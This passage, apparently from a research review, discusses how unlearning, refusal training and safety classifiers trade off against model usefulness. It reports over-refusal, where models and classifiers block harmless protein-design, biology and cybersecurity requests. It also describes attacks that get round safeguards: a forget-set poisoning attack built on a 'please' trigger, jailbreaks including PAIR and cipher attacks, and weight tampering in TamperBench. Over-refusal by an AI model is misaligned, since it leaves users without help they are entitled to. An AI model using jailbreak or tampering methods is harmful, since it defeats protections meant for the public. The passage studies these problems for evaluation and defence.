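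The training objective also affects how much general performance a model loses. Lee and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic, then tried to suppress multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. After RMU, accuracy was 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its guesses evenly over all tokens on the forget set, did better on both, with 80% and 1.3%. Fine-tuning quickly restored the suppressed skills after either method.

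### When harmless words set off the suppression

A suppressed model has to behave differently on dangerous and harmless text, so it has to learn some feature that separates them, and it may learn the wrong one. For example, a forget set might contain the sentence "The author of *The Glass Orchard* was born in Oslo". Gradient ascent penalises every correct prediction in that sentence, including "The Glass" after "The author of", where all the preceding words are harmless. The loss doesn't distinguish the title from the common words around it, so a model can learn to fail on both.

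Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, tested how bad this can get. They assumed a malicious user who could submit text for a company to unlearn but had no control over the algorithm. The user reworded about a third of the TOFU questions so that they contained "please", which added about 2% to the number of tokens. The researchers then measured how much of the correct answer the unlearned models gave to questions they should still have been able to answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B when it had to forget 10% of the data:

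| Model | Questions without "please" | Questions with "please" |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.940 | 0.926 |
| Gradient difference | 0.702 | 0.683 |
| Gradient difference, reworded forget set | 0.752 | 0.160 |
| NPO | 0.734 | 0.732 |
| NPO, reworded forget set | 0.765 | 0.217 |

A developer who tested the sabotaged models only on ordinary questions would have seen slightly better scores than without the attack. The usual retain loss doesn't prevent this, because the retain set may not contain the harmless words that are common in the forget set.

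The researchers also tried joining a prompt from the forget set to one from the retain set and training the model to answer the retained part anyway. On Llama, this brought the scores with "please" back up to 0.684 for gradient difference and 0.734 for NPO. It worked much less well on Mistral 7B, where the score for gradient difference rose only from 0.056 to 0.216.

This was a deliberate attack, and without it "please" did almost no harm. But the forget sets used for safety also contain common words, such as "virus" and "protein" in a collection of biology papers. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes RMU models that misbehave on general-knowledge questions that include words from the forget set. The paper compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model's training data, except that here the developer plants it by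 accident. That would help explain why RMU hurt performance on introductory virology so much more than on general knowledge.

### Refusing harmless requests

Models trained to refuse have a similar problem, known as over-refusal. A model that has learned to refuse questions about killing people may also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

How often models refuse harmless prompts depends heavily on which prompts are used. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on thousands of prompts from public benchmarks in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts on XSTest, an older set of 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, and between 15.2% and 45.2% on the newer FalseReject. A developer could truthfully report its model's result on either benchmark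 as the over-refusal rate.

Refusals can affect specialist work more. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design tasks, worded almost identically but with different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and one from the most tightly regulated group of pathogens and toxins. The researchers gave each task to 19 models five times in May 2026. For the human proteins, which carry no particular risk, 20.0% of replies were refusals (845 of 4,226), and three models refused more than half the time. Across all three kinds of target, the models' refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

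Models that refused more requests were not always better at telling sensitive ones from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless targets from its rate on the most sensitive ones. This difference was 65% smaller for Claude Opus 4.7 than for earlier versions, because it refused more of the harmless requests and was no better at catching the sensitive ones.

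Over-refusal can also come from outside the model's weights. Many companies put a separate classifier in front of the model to block requests before the model can answer. Jordan attributes 73.7% of Claude Opus 5's over-refusals on another benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard, to such a classifier. Weidener and colleagues likewise think the high refusal rates they saw for Anthropic's models reflect the service they used to access the models more than the models themselves.

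These blocks can lower benchmark scores directly. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one independent tester's index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, got refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores that included the weaker model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The gap between the two sets is a kind of utility drop that occurs without any change in what Fable 5 knows.

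Anthropic's reports show that safeguards from one company can differ in how much legitimate use they block. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely refused legitimate prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. It also found that on coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic deliberately kept Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers broad enough to block some harmless uses because the model had become more capable at hacking.

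### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods on Llama 3 8B, using texts on dangerous biology as the forget set. RMU and NPO both brought the WMDP biology score close to guessing, at 27% and 28%. NPO lowered the model's scores for the letters A, B, C and D to nearly the same value, so the model was unlikely to write any of them. RMU changed the letters' ranking but left them as likely answers. When asked to write out an answer to a dangerous question, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string, and the RMU model produced English words that didn't answer it.

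This is relevant to the earlier question about the model that scores 30% on a hazard test. With NPO, the score falls at least partly because the model stops treating the four letters as possible answers, which is a formatting fault.

The damage extended to harmless tasks. Fan and colleagues tested instruction following with IFEval and school mathematics with GSM8K, which both require the model to write its answer. NPO did much worse than RMU on these tests, although their averages on three multiple-choice tests were similar. DPO looked no better than NPO on MMLU but stayed close to the original model on the written tests, so a developer who looked only at MMLU would have missed DPO's main advantage.

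Another refusal method, IDK+AP, lost far more utility than DPO. Its loss raises the probability of the refusal's exact words, whereas DPO only has to make the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer. Fan and colleagues suspect that this stricter target caused the damage, and running DPO for a few epochs first did reduce it. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

Measurements of ordinary text support the same conclusion. In experiments by Li, Li and colleagues on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, perplexity was 26.8 after gradient ascent and 15.2 after ELM, a method that trains the model to write about the dangerous subject as a novice would. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. General accuracy differed by only 1.4 points, at 57.5% after gradient ascent and 58.9% after ELM. Gradient ascent also suppressed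 less, leaving the WMDP biology score at 36.7%, compared with 32.3% for ELM.

### What the retain set leaves out

The retain loss protects only the abilities that the retain set exercises. Fan and colleagues used Wikipedia text, which contains little conversation and few worked calculations or instructions to follow, so the decline in written answers is unsurprising. Łucki and colleagues added general conversations to the training data for DPO and NPO to preserve usefulness, but MMLU scores still fell by several points.

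The gradient example shows how such a loss can go unnoticed. The developer removed the part of g_f that pointed along g_r, which is an average over the retain set. Suppose users also hold conversations that the retain set doesn't cover, and that the gradient for these, g_u, has length 1, a cosine of 0.3 with g_f and no overlap with g_r. The step along g_⊥ then raises the loss on these conversations by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, the same increase the retain set would have had without the correction. Because the developer measures no increase on the retain set, they don't see that the model has become worse for users.

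Averaging can also hide losses within the retain set. If a step makes the model slightly better at history and slightly worse at chemistry, the average may not change.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

Some of the largest recorded losses come from safety training with no retain set. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. They trained it for five epochs on 1,000 harmful questions. One version of the training data, DirectRefusal, paired each question with a short fixed thought and a refusal, while the other, SafeChain, used replies with long chains of thought. They then measured the model's accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that it answered harmfully.

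| Model | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe by this measure but lowered its reasoning score by 31 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 48.8%. Huang and colleagues call this loss the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines it as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance did not drop.

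It seems unlikely that 1,000 refusals erased half of the model's mathematical ability. Every training example showed a short thought followed by a refusal, so the model may have learned to think less. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their results are consistent with it, since training on SafeChain's long chains of thought lowered the score by only 7 points, but SafeChain also improved safety much less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), however, cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning.

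The loss in general performance also varies a great deal between models. With SafeChain, a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size lost only 1.01 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, or two of its 198 questions. Its rate of harmful answers fell modestly, from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points on GPQA, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

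Huang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's model lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain replies, so the training data resembled the model's own writing. *ThinkSafe* (2026) builds on this idea by steering a model towards refusing and then training it on the safety reasoning it writes. On Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, this gave better safety than GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, with comparable reasoning and much less training time. During safety training, other researchers freeze the weights that matter most for reasoning.

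Developers can also act before fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic text to the pretraining data to make models better aligned from the start, and found only a marginal effect on general capabilities. Neither this approach nor *ThinkSafe* is meant to remove knowledge from a model, so their small losses in general performance are good for users but aren't evidence that any knowledge was removed.

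## How attack success and general performance are measured together

Attacks on a safeguard can also lower a model's general performance. If an attack stops a model from refusing but leaves it writing nonsense, the attacker gains little, and counting refusals alone overstates the danger. The opposite mistake is to credit a safeguard with protection when it has simply broken the model. For example, Fan and colleagues took a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books with RMU and stored its weights in 4 bits each, a common way to save memory. The model's score for knowledge of the books fell from 24.4 to 8.2, but its score for the knowledge it was supposed to keep also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8, so the first drop is not by itself evidence of better forgetting.

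Lost ability can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is, depending on the judge that scores its answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on multiple-choice science questions. Afterwards one of them, Qwen 3 4B, answered even harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a judge model from Meta, rated many of these letters as unsafe. The most accurate version of the model had a harmful-answer rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0% before fine-tuning, and much of that rise probably came from Llama Guard misrating single-letter answers.

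### Willing but less able

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT after trying to reproduce a published jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The jailbreak's inventors had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4, but the answers turned out to be mostly vacuous or incoherent. Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks damage a model's ability to answer. A StrongREJECT score reflects both ability and willingness, so in 2024 they ran two experiments in which willingness could not affect the results.

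"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" reports two experiments on how jailbreaks affect a model's ability. The first applied 37 jailbreaks to forbidden requests and gave them to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Dolphin would have answered the requests without a jailbreak, so any difference between jailbreaks had to come from their effect on its ability. The second applied the same jailbreaks to harmless MMLU questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in ordinary models also tended to produce the worst answers.

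The MMLU experiment used only 171 questions, so for a model that gets 80% right, each jailbreak's score is uncertain by about 6 points either way. The researchers also measured willingness by searching for refusal phrases, so gibberish caused by a jailbreak can easily be counted as willingness. This may explain some of the trend.

### The jailbreak tax

To measure how much a jailbreak reduces a model's ability, researchers need questions with known answers and the same model without its safeguard. They rarely have either for harmful requests. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore used harmless questions. They instructed or fine-tuned models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, then tried to jailbreak the models. With a simple instruction, Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

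They tested eight attacks and kept two results apart. The success rate is the share of questions that the model answers in the required format instead of refusing. The jailbroken accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. The tax compares that accuracy with the original model's:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems. Under PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewording the request, the accuracy of its answers fell by 91%, to about 8%. Adding an instruction that cancelled the ban on answering did not reduce accuracy, and fine-tuning the refusals away reduced it only slightly. The model could evidently still do the mathematics, so the loss came from PAIR rather than the safeguard.

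Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between an attack's success rate and its tax, which is why neither number is enough. Suppose a model originally gets 80% of questions right. Attack A succeeds 95% of the time with a tax of 90%, and attack B succeeds 20% of the time with no tax. The chance of a correct answer to a given question is

A: 0.95 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.90) = 7.6%

B: 0.20 × 0.80 = 16%

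B gives twice as many correct answers as A, even though A's success rate is nearly five times as high. An attacker who can retry would prefer B even more strongly, because a wrong answer may be harder to recognise than a refusal.

The researchers also tested a safeguard that a company had deployed. They had another model rewrite GSM8K problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. Because odd wording might make a problem harder, they also made a version about unicorns and potions and kept only the problems that Claude could solve in that form. PAIR and a similar attack got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. In one example from a different model, a jailbroken answer worked through a smuggler's pay rises in detail but got 7 kilograms instead of the correct 20.

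PAIR was also one of the most effective attacks in the tests by Souly and colleagues. The two findings are probably compatible, because a request for a fraudulent letter keeps its meaning when reworded, while a mathematics problem can become unsolvable if the rewording drops a number. The loss in performance therefore depends on the task as well as the attack, and a loss measured on school mathematics may be a poor guide to the loss on chemistry.

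Newer models lose less performance when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured the models' accuracy on five benchmarks, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The average loss was 33.1% of the original accuracy for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting.

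Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit when they compared Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. The choice of attacks may explain the difference. Of the 28 jailbreaks in the Anthropic study, 19 hide the request in a cipher, and a weak model often fails because it can't decode the question. In a review of transcripts from three of the models, the correlation between decoding success and accuracy was 0.79.

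Averages over many jailbreaks can also mislead, because most of these 28 don't get past the classifiers that now guard Anthropic's models. The strongest one that does, an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, evaded the classifier on 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts and reduced the guarded models' accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe. However, in a preliminary test on a longer, agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%.

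### TamperBench

Besides using prompts, anyone who has a model's weights can attack it by tampering, which means changing the weights or internal activations to undo its safeguards. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a standard test for tampering that measures harm and utility together. Earlier papers on defences had each used their own attacks and scores, so their results could not be compared.

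The test assumes an attacker with complete access to the model who wants it to be both compliant and competent. There are nine kinds of tampering:

- Six fine-tune the model on harmful examples. One of these changes all the weights, and another, called LoRA, trains a small set of added weights, which is cheaper. A third uses examples in French. The other three, known as jailbreak-tuning, attach a jailbreak to every example.
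- Two fine-tune it on ordinary text from books, one with all the weights and one with LoRA, to find out whether innocent customisation also weakens the safeguards.
- One, the embedding attack, leaves the weights alone and adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model.

The fine-tuning attacks each use 1,350 examples. How much damage they do depends on settings such as the learning rate and the number of training steps, and a model can look resistant merely because the tester chose badly. For each pair of model and attack, the procedure is therefore as follows:

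1. Score the original model on StrongREJECT for harm and on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro for utility.
2. Run the attack 40 times with different settings. A search program picks each new combination in the light of earlier results, aiming for the highest StrongREJECT score.
3. Discard every run in which the MMLU-Pro score fell by more than 10% of its original value.
4. Report the most harmful run that remains.

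For the embedding attack alone, the researchers used one published configuration, because each run takes seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run.

They applied this to 21 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist attack. All 21 scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one attack that stayed within the 10% limit on lost utility. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack for 14 of the models, with an average score of 0.84, but plain fine-tuning on harmful examples was nearly as harmful, at 0.82. In smaller trials on larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93.

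The models started from different scores, so 0.74 doesn't represent the same change for each of them. Mistral 7B Instruct already scored 0.64 before tampering.

The third step makes a large difference. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit and chose the most harmful run regardless of its general performance, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. That is not far above guessing, so the model had lost most of its knowledge. Loosening the limit to 20% also led to higher harm scores, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models.

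The second step searches only for harm and applies the limit on lost general performance afterwards. Many of the 40 runs may therefore test settings that ruin the model's general performance. A search that took both measures into account might find more harmful models within the limit, so the published scores are better evidence of weakness than of resistance.

The limit also can't correct for a model that was weak to begin with. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-weight one averaged 0.84. The small model scored lower mostly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. Its lower score is not a sign of sturdier safeguards, since the two models refused about equally often (12% and 10% of requests).

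### What one utility test can stand in for

A limit on how far MMLU-Pro scores may fall protects against broken models only if those scores fall when other abilities do. Hossain and colleagues checked this on 48 combinations of model and attack. MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10% in 28 of them, and scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding did too in 79–89% of those cases.

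That is decent agreement, but it covers the wrong cases. The protocol keeps the models whose MMLU-Pro score has not fallen much, so it would be more useful to know how often the other abilities drop sharply in those models. The earlier unlearning results suggest that this happens, since NPO hurt written answers far more than multiple-choice scores.

The harm scores agree less well. Changes in StrongREJECT scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with changes in JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, where 1 would mean that both tests put the cases in the same order. The correlation was 0.66 with SafetyGap, which covers help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and 0.54 with Policy-Eval, which scores answers against companies' usage policies. A defence could therefore look successful on one test and mediocre on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found disagreement between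 tests. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

Changes in harm, measured by StrongREJECT, and in utility, measured by MMLU-Pro, were only weakly correlated (−0.39), so neither can be inferred from the other.

Changes in score on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology such as designing protocols and interpreting figures, were uncorrelated with changes in MMLU-Pro score. This is the most awkward result for anyone worried about biological weapons, because a steady MMLU-Pro score does not show whether a model's ability in laboratory biology has changed. Small models may do so poorly on LAB-Bench that their scores have little room to fall, which would weaken any correlation.

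Scores on legitimate tasks closely related to the hazardous ones can indicate whether a model still has the skills an attacker wants after an attack, and how much a safeguard reduces performance for the users most likely to notice. A general benchmark can miss this kind of narrow damage. For example, the unlearning method RMU damaged performance on introductory virology, but this hardly affected the average MMLU score. General benchmarks are still useful for detecting widespread damage.

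The tasks should also require reasoning, because jailbreaks may do more damage to performance where reasoning matters. In the Anthropic study, jailbreaks lowered scores by an average of 12.0% on the biology part of WMDP, where reasoning before answering hardly helps, and by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test where it helps a lot. Testing only recall would have underestimated the loss. The link to reasoning is only suggestive, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, because the study used just five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length.

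### Absolute and relative drops

How large a loss looks depends on whether it is measured as a share of the starting score or in percentage points. Jailbreaks lowered Haiku 4.5's scores by 33.1% and Opus 4.6's by 7.7%, so Haiku's relative loss was more than four times as large. Haiku's loss was less than three times as large in percentage points (20.4 against 7.1). The relative gap is wider because Haiku started from lower scores.

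A relative limit such as TamperBench's 10% lets a strong model lose more points than a weak one. A model that starts at 80% may lose 8 points, and one that starts at 20% may lose only 2. But on a test where guessing gets 10%, the limit is looser for the weak model as a share of the points that reflect knowledge. The weak model may lose 2 of 10, or 20%, while the strong one may lose 8 of 70, or 11%.

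Guessing also puts a ceiling on the jailbreak tax. Llama 3.1 70B scored 79.2% on the biology questions from WMDP. If a jailbreak destroyed everything it knew and it picked letters at random, it would still get 25%, and the tax would be

(79.2 − 25) / 79.2 = 68%

On GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number, the same loss of ability would give a tax of nearly 100%. A tax of 60% therefore means that the model has lost nearly all its ability on WMDP but keeps a good deal of it on GSM8K. Dividing the drop in score by the number of points the original model scored above guessing, 54.2 in this case, would put the two tests on the same scale.

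### Choosing an answer and writing one

Multiple-choice tests are objective and easy to run, but an attacker wants written help. Fan and colleagues therefore scored twelve unlearning methods on both multiple-choice and written answers. For the written version of WMDP, the score was the share of replies that a separate model judged to imply the correct answer.

Refusal methods scored poorly on forgetting when tested with multiple choice, but their scores on written answers varied widely, with DPO doing best among them. The written score measures whether an answer implies the correct one, so a method can also score well by breaking the model until it writes meaningless strings. NPO and related methods generally had the best forgetting scores, but when Fan and colleagues also considered utility, these methods ranked last as a group and methods like RMU ranked first.

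The "open" version of WMDP still lists the four options in the prompt, and two worked examples show the model how to reply with one of them. A model can pass by recognising the right option and copying it out, which is much easier than explaining a procedure from memory. This test is closer to real use than comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the four answer letters, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could get from an open-ended request.

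Free-form answers have to be scored by a judge, which introduces its own errors. According to the instructions reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the StrongREJECT judge should choose the higher rating when it is unsure, which makes attacks look a little more successful. Hossain and colleagues scored their tampered models with two versions of this judge. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 with one version and 0.62 with the other. Most comparisons between models came out the same way with both, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the scores themselves, and the figure of 0.74 depends on the judge used.

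*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also found that the choice of judge affected the rates of unsafe answers more than the ranking of the models, though some models did change places. One judge, Claude Opus, gave almost the same ratings when it rated the same answers again, but this does not show that its ratings were correct, and agreement between different judges was lower. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) points out that most safety benchmarks still treat the judge as a fixed technical detail.

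A program that grades multiple-choice answers by looking for a letter can also make mistakes, because it marks a correct option as wrong if the model writes it out in words. Hossain and colleagues had a language model regrade the MMLU-Pro answers, and it agreed with their program 98.4% of the time. The main exception was a defended model that often left out the letter, so some of its apparent loss of knowledge was a formatting error.

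### Trade-off curves and single points

Most methods have a setting that trades safety against usefulness, so a single pair of scores depends on where the researchers set it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues illustrate this with SafeLoRA, which adjusts the changes LoRA fine-tuning makes to a model in order to preserve its safety training. They trained many versions of each model and picked either the most accurate or the least harmful.

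| Model and task | Version | Accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | Before fine-tuning | 45.94 | 5.11 |
| | LoRA, most accurate | 68.46 | 6.93 |
| | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.78 | 3.18 |
| | SafeLoRA, least harmful | 49.73 | 2.50 |
| Qwen 3 8B, science questions | Before fine-tuning | 23.73 | 6.80 |
| | LoRA, most accurate | 77.73 | 5.71 |
| | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 75.93 | 9.74 |
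| | SafeLoRA, least harmful | 67.80 | 6.57 |

On Llama, a paper could truthfully report that SafeLoRA lowers accuracy by less than 1 point or by nearly 19, depending on the version. The researchers used 1,840 harmful prompts, so switching from the most accurate version to the least harmful one lowers accuracy by 18 points and prevents about a dozen harmful answers. Few developers would accept that trade-off, but they can only reject it if they see both results. On Qwen there is no such trade-off, because both SafeLoRA versions are less accurate and more harmful than plain LoRA.

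A trade-off curve plots each version of a model as a point, with utility on one axis and harm on the other. The curve joins the points that no other version beats on both measures. For a safeguard, these are the versions with the least harm at each level of utility, and for an attack they are the versions with the most. If one method's curve is better at every level of utility, that method is better overall. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much utility the user is willing to lose.

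TamperBench's main result is one point on such a curve, at a utility loss of 10%. TamperBench justifies having a limit well, but 10% doesn't mark any particular change in the model. An attacker who wants a single set of instructions might accept a model that has become much worse at everything else, while one who needs help over several months probably wouldn't. Curves can also show improvements that a single run would hide. When a LoRA attack used 3,000 harmful examples instead of 64, the StrongREJECT scores of its strongest runs rose from about 0.63 to about 0.7 at a similar utility.

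### Sampling error

Even a well-chosen limit is only as precise as the test behind it. Suppose a model gets 45% of TamperBench's 560 MMLU-Pro questions right, which is about what Llama 3 8B Instruct scores. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 560) = 0.041

or 4.1 points either way. The 10% limit allows this model to lose 4.5 points, so the uncertainty in one score is nearly as large as the whole allowance.

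Comparing two scores makes it worse if each comes from its own random set of 560 questions. For a fall from 45% to 40.5%, the errors combine to

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 560 + 0.405 × 0.595 / 560) = 0.058

A measured drop of 4.5 points, give or take 5.8, could easily be no drop at all.

Using the same questions before and after helps, because a question that is hard for the original model is usually hard for the altered one too. Only the questions on which the result changes affect the difference. Let b be the share that the model got right before and wrong after, and c the share that went the other way. The drop is b − c, and its margin is

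1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

where n is the number of questions. Say the model got 252 questions right at first, then lost 45 of them and gained 20 others. It now has 227 right, a drop of 4.5 points. With b = 45/560 and c = 20/560, the margin is 2.8 points, less than half of what it was with separate questions.

The model has therefore almost certainly got worse, plausibly by anywhere from 1.7 to 7.3 points, or about 4% to 16% of the original score. The limit in this example is 25.2 questions, so the model passes if its net loss is 25 questions and fails if it is 26. If the same proportions held on all 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.6 points.

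Pairing helps less when an attack changes many answers in both directions. If the model had lost 112 correct answers and gained 87, the drop would again be 25 questions, but the margin would be 4.9 points. Reporting b and c separately is therefore worthwhile. It also shows when an attack has changed many more answers than the net drop suggests.

Selecting from many runs can make an attack look less damaging to general performance than it is. In the first example, a run that really lowers the model's ability by 12% has roughly a one-in-four chance of scoring within the 10% limit by luck. A search that tries 40 runs and keeps the most harmful one within the limit will sometimes choose a run that passed by luck and did more damage than its score shows. Retesting the chosen run on new questions would correct this bias. It is too small to overturn the finding that all 21 models are vulnerable,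 but it matters when comparing similar results.

Harm scores also have sampling error. Souly and colleagues calculate that, with 313 requests, a StrongREJECT score has a 90% margin of error of 0.046 in the worst case, when half the answers score 0 and half score 1. The 95% margin is 0.055. After its most harmful attack, Qwen3-4B scored 0.85 and its base version 0.89. This gap is too small to show on its own that the extra training made the model harder to tamper with.

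## Tests of whether suppressed knowledge is still in the model

A model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped showing it. Researchers try to tell the difference with recovery tests, which are attempts to bring the knowledge back. The reasoning behind these tests has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model fails at the task.
2. A small intervention makes it succeed.
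3. The intervention could not have taught it the answers.
4. Therefore the knowledge was already in the model.

The first two premises are easy to check, and the argument works whatever the reason for the failure. For example, some models fail because they have stopped treating the letters A to D as possible answers. If a little training fixes that and the model then picks the right letters on questions it wasn't trained on, it already had the knowledge before that training.

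The third premise is the hard one, because fine-tuning can teach a model new knowledge, and large models learn fast. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* reports an experiment on a Qwen model with 9 billion weights that had never seen 20 of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. After five passes through 200 questions and answers about them, the model scored 90.9% on extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model needs to see before it can complete the rest. If a researcher had "unlearned" these authors from another model and then tested it with the same training, the answers would have come back whether or not the unlearning had removed them.

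Deeb and Roger point out that without a reliable baseline, counting the training steps doesn't show whether the knowledge was hidden or gone either.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by never retraining the model on the facts they test. They take a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another and apply an unlearning method to all of them. They then retrain the model on a randomly chosen group, T, and test it on the rest, V. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980, so if retraining on the first fact brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights. This can happen because an unlearning method tends to hide all its target facts in similar ways, so whatever undoes the hiding for T may also undo it for V.

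They used four datasets:

- *Years* asks when major events of the 20th century happened.
- *MMLU* is the general-knowledge test, with its subjects sorted into ten categories that have little in common. The model had to forget five categories and keep the other five.
- *WMDP-Deduped* contains 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and computer security. The researchers removed questions that overlapped or tested a skill.
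- *Random Birthdays* pairs invented names with random birth years, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

They divided each dataset into five groups of 157 facts, retrained on four groups (628 facts) and tested on the fifth. They did this twice with different test groups, which gives a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The model was Llama 3 8B, and the unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on false answers. They kept the unlearning mild enough that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5% of its original value. The measure of success was

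recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T

Also retraining the original model controls for gains that come only from practising the question format. For the three datasets Llama had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method.

That figure is not corrected for guessing. Suppose the original model gets 65% of four-option questions right and the retrained one gets 57.2%, a recovery rate of 88%. A model that had lost all the knowledge would still get about 25% right by guessing, a recovery rate of 38%. Counting only points above chance, the retrained model has 32.2 of the original's 40, or about 80%. Even with this correction, most of the knowledge survived.

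### Checking the test on models with known contents

Deeb and Roger used the invented birthdays to check the third premise directly. They took a model that had never learned the birthdays, trained it on T and tested it on V. Its accuracy was 31.2%, which is close to guessing, especially since this was the best result from several learning rates and lengths of training. The same check isn't possible for the other datasets, because Llama had already learned those facts. For those datasets, the premise depends on the researchers' judgement that the facts are independent and, for WMDP, also on a filter that discarded three-quarters of the questions.

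They also checked that the test could detect hidden knowledge by building a model that certainly had some. They fine-tuned only the first half of Llama's layers on the birthdays, until the model reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers and ran gradient difference on the second half, so everything the first half had learned was still there. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the training had to suppress particular birthdays rather than the whole subject, which should make the suppression harder to undo. Accuracy fell to 35% on the suppressed birthdays and was 82% on the others. Retraining on T raised accuracy on the suppressed birthdays to 83%.

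The test did not always recover the birthdays. When the researchers taught Llama the birthdays without restricting the layers and then had it unlearn them, the recovery rate was high for RMU but under 35% for gradient difference and for training on false answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, the two low rates are close to the accuracy of the model that had never learned them. These two methods may have removed the information, since the test recovered birthdays in the control.

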